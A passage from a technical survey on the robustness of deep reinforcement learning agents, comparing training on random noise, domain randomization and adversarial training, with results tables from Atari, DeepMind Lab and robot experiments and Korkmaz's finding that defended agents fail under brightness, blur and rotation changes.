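| | Randomized | 99.6% | 84.4% | 15.3% |
| DeepMind Lab | Ordinary | 352.5 | 163.5 | 53.6% |
| | Randomized | 368.0 | 184.0 | 50.0% |

Random training clearly helped in the first task, but only slightly in the other two. All three results are against one weak attack, and stronger attacks have broken agents that withstood simple ones. The random layers also make the agent's gradients noisy. Li and colleagues warn that randomness in a model can defeat standard attacks without making the model safer, so they average the gradient over many draws before attacking. An attack on Lee and colleagues' agents that skipped this step would make them look more robust than they are.

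Earlier work on agents is consistent with this. Kos and Song found that retraining on random noise gave their agents some resistance to FGSM, although their preliminary results suggested that retraining on attacked frames may work better. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) also reports that agents trained under attack were more robust to later attacks.

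The linear policy discussed earlier suggests why noise might help a little and then stop. Training pushes the decision boundary further away as long as noise still causes mistakes. Once the boundary is five standard deviations away, noise changes the action only about 3 times in 10 million, so the agent has almost no mistakes left to learn from. With σ = 0.1, this happens at a distance of 0.5. An attack that changes every pixel of a Pong frame by 0.01 has a length of 0.84, which is enough to cross the boundary.

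Stronger tests gave less encouraging results. Sutton and colleagues found that training image classifiers with large random noise made them much less accurate without significantly reducing their vulnerability to attack. In the experiments described earlier, noise-trained classifiers and the car trained with random actions also did far worse under attack than under random disturbances.

Training on noise is more useful when the agent keeps adding noise to its inputs after training, as certified agents do. Li and colleagues train their classifiers to give stable answers under noise, but they explicitly do not claim that this training alone makes the classifiers robust to attacks.

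Recent studies have tested whether training on random perturbations helps against new kinds of disturbance, but not against strong attackers. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small tool-using language model on randomly perturbed tasks and found that the performance loss from runtime errors shrank by about 27%, although the model had never met such errors in training. The paper attributes this to the model retrying more persistently. Retrying helps if errors occur at random, but an adversary could make every retry fail.

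For robots, the usual form of random training is domain randomization, which draws new physical parameters, such as masses, for every episode. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that its success depends on the parameter ranges the developer chooses. *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes both domain randomization and training against an adversary in one software library, which should make direct comparisons easier. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of agents trained only on random perturbations against attackers trained to beat them.

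### When training against attacks makes agents more fragile

Robustness to chosen perturbations doesn't always carry over to ordinary changes either. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the frames of Atari games in simple ways that require no knowledge of the agent's network, such as rotating or blurring them. In Pong, rotating every frame by 3 degrees lowered an ordinary agent's score by 99% of the gap between its normal score and the lowest possible one. A standard gradient-based attack lowered the score by about the same amount.

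Korkmaz also tested agents trained with RADIAL and with SA-DDQN, a version of the SA-DQN defence. The table gives the share of the score lost under three of the changes.

| Change to the frames | Game | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | BankHeist | 0.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| | Pong | 80.5% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Brightness and contrast | BankHeist | 88.1% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| | Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
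| Compression artifacts | BankHeist | 96.0% | 100% | 98.4% |
| | Pong | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |

These results alone do not show that the defended agents are more fragile. SA-DDQN almost completely resisted blur in BankHeist, and most of the other losses are so close to 100% that the differences mean little. Korkmaz used the same settings that had already hurt ordinary agents' performance, which left little room for the defended agents to do worse.

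Varying the size of each change gives stronger evidence. When Korkmaz raised the brightness setting from 3.1 to 20, the defended agents lost almost their whole score, while ordinary agents were barely affected. The ordinary agents were more robust than the defended ones across a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings.

Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so an agent trained to ignore such detail may become more sensitive to broad changes like brightness. The results don't contradict the proofs for these defences, because a proof for changes of up to one grey level per pixel doesn't cover a larger shift in brightness. It also doesn't cover a rotation, which can turn pixels at the edge of the ball from white to black.

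Training against an adversary can also help with changes of a different type. In *Taming the Adversary*, robots trained against harmful external forces also coped better when their masses differed from those in training, most clearly in a task of balancing a double pendulum. Nearly all the defended MuJoCo agents described earlier also lost less than 4% of their return under random noise. That noise stayed within the budget the agents had trained for, while Korkmaz's changes went well beyond it.

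Random testing works well for finding failures like the ones Korkmaz describes. If a slightly brighter screen makes an agent lose nearly every game, a tester who thinks to vary the brightness will discover this within a few episodes.
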